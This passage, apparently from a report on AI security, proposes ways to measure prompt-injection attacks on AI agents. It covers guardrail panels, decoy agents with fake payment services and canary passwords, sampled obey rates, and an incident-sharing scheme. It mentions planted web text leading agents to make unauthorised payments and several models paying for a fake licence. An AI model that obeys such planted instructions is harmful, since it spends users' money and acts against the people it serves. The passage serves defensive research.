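In *Cybersecurity in 2026* (2026), Palo Alto Networks, the parent company of Unit 42, reviewed its own predictions. It wrote that when technology leaps forward, the speed and impact of the resulting trends are "much harder to forecast", and that the first half of 2026 had left many people catching up. That seems fair, and it applies as much to predictions that attacks will increase as to predictions that they won't. Google, Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks also sell security products, so they have less to lose from predicting too many attacks than from predicting too few.

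A forecaster could do better by choosing a question with a definite answer, such as whether any company will confirm from its logs, before the end of 2027, that planted text made an agent send more than $1 million in unauthorised payments. A single outcome would not show whether a forecast of 20% was good, but comparing forecasts with outcomes over fifty such questions would show whose probabilities were reliable.

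### Data that would make forecasts better

A guardrail company could follow a fixed panel of customers for two years and publish monthly counts of the pages their agents read, the pages it flagged and the flagged pages that a person confirmed as attacks. It would also run the original detector alongside each new version. With 24 monthly figures, analysts could tell a steady rise in attacks from a single jump. The panel would gradually become less typical of new customers, so the company would need to start another one every year or so.

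Decoy agents could show what happens after a page reaches a model. Researchers would give an agent an invented user, ordinary tasks, a payment service they control and fake passwords that trigger an alert when used. They would record everything the model read and did. When the agent did something suspicious, they would rerun the task several times with and without the planted text to see whether the text caused it.

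If such an agent opened pages at random, it would have to read about 370,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one payload, based on the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Searching for software errors, job advertisements and cheap goods should work better, because people have already planted text there. The researchers would also need to run several models, because only four of the 26 that Zscaler tested paid for the fake licence.

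Model providers could supply confirmed outcomes from real use, if their privacy rules allow it. They could take a random sample of 1,000 sessions in which an agent read a planted instruction, and publish how many agents obeyed. If three did, the rate would be 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%. That range is wide, but it would still be more useful than a guess. Repeating the sample every quarter would show whether new models were harder to fool outside the laboratory.

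Companies also need a way to share incidents without embarrassing themselves. In aviation, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes. A similar report for agents would record the text that reached the model, the tools it could use, the calls it made and the loss, even if it was zero. If companies used the same identifier for each payload, cases like the PayPal page would not be counted twice, and researchers could compare lists from different companies to make a much better estimate of how many attacks none of them had seen.
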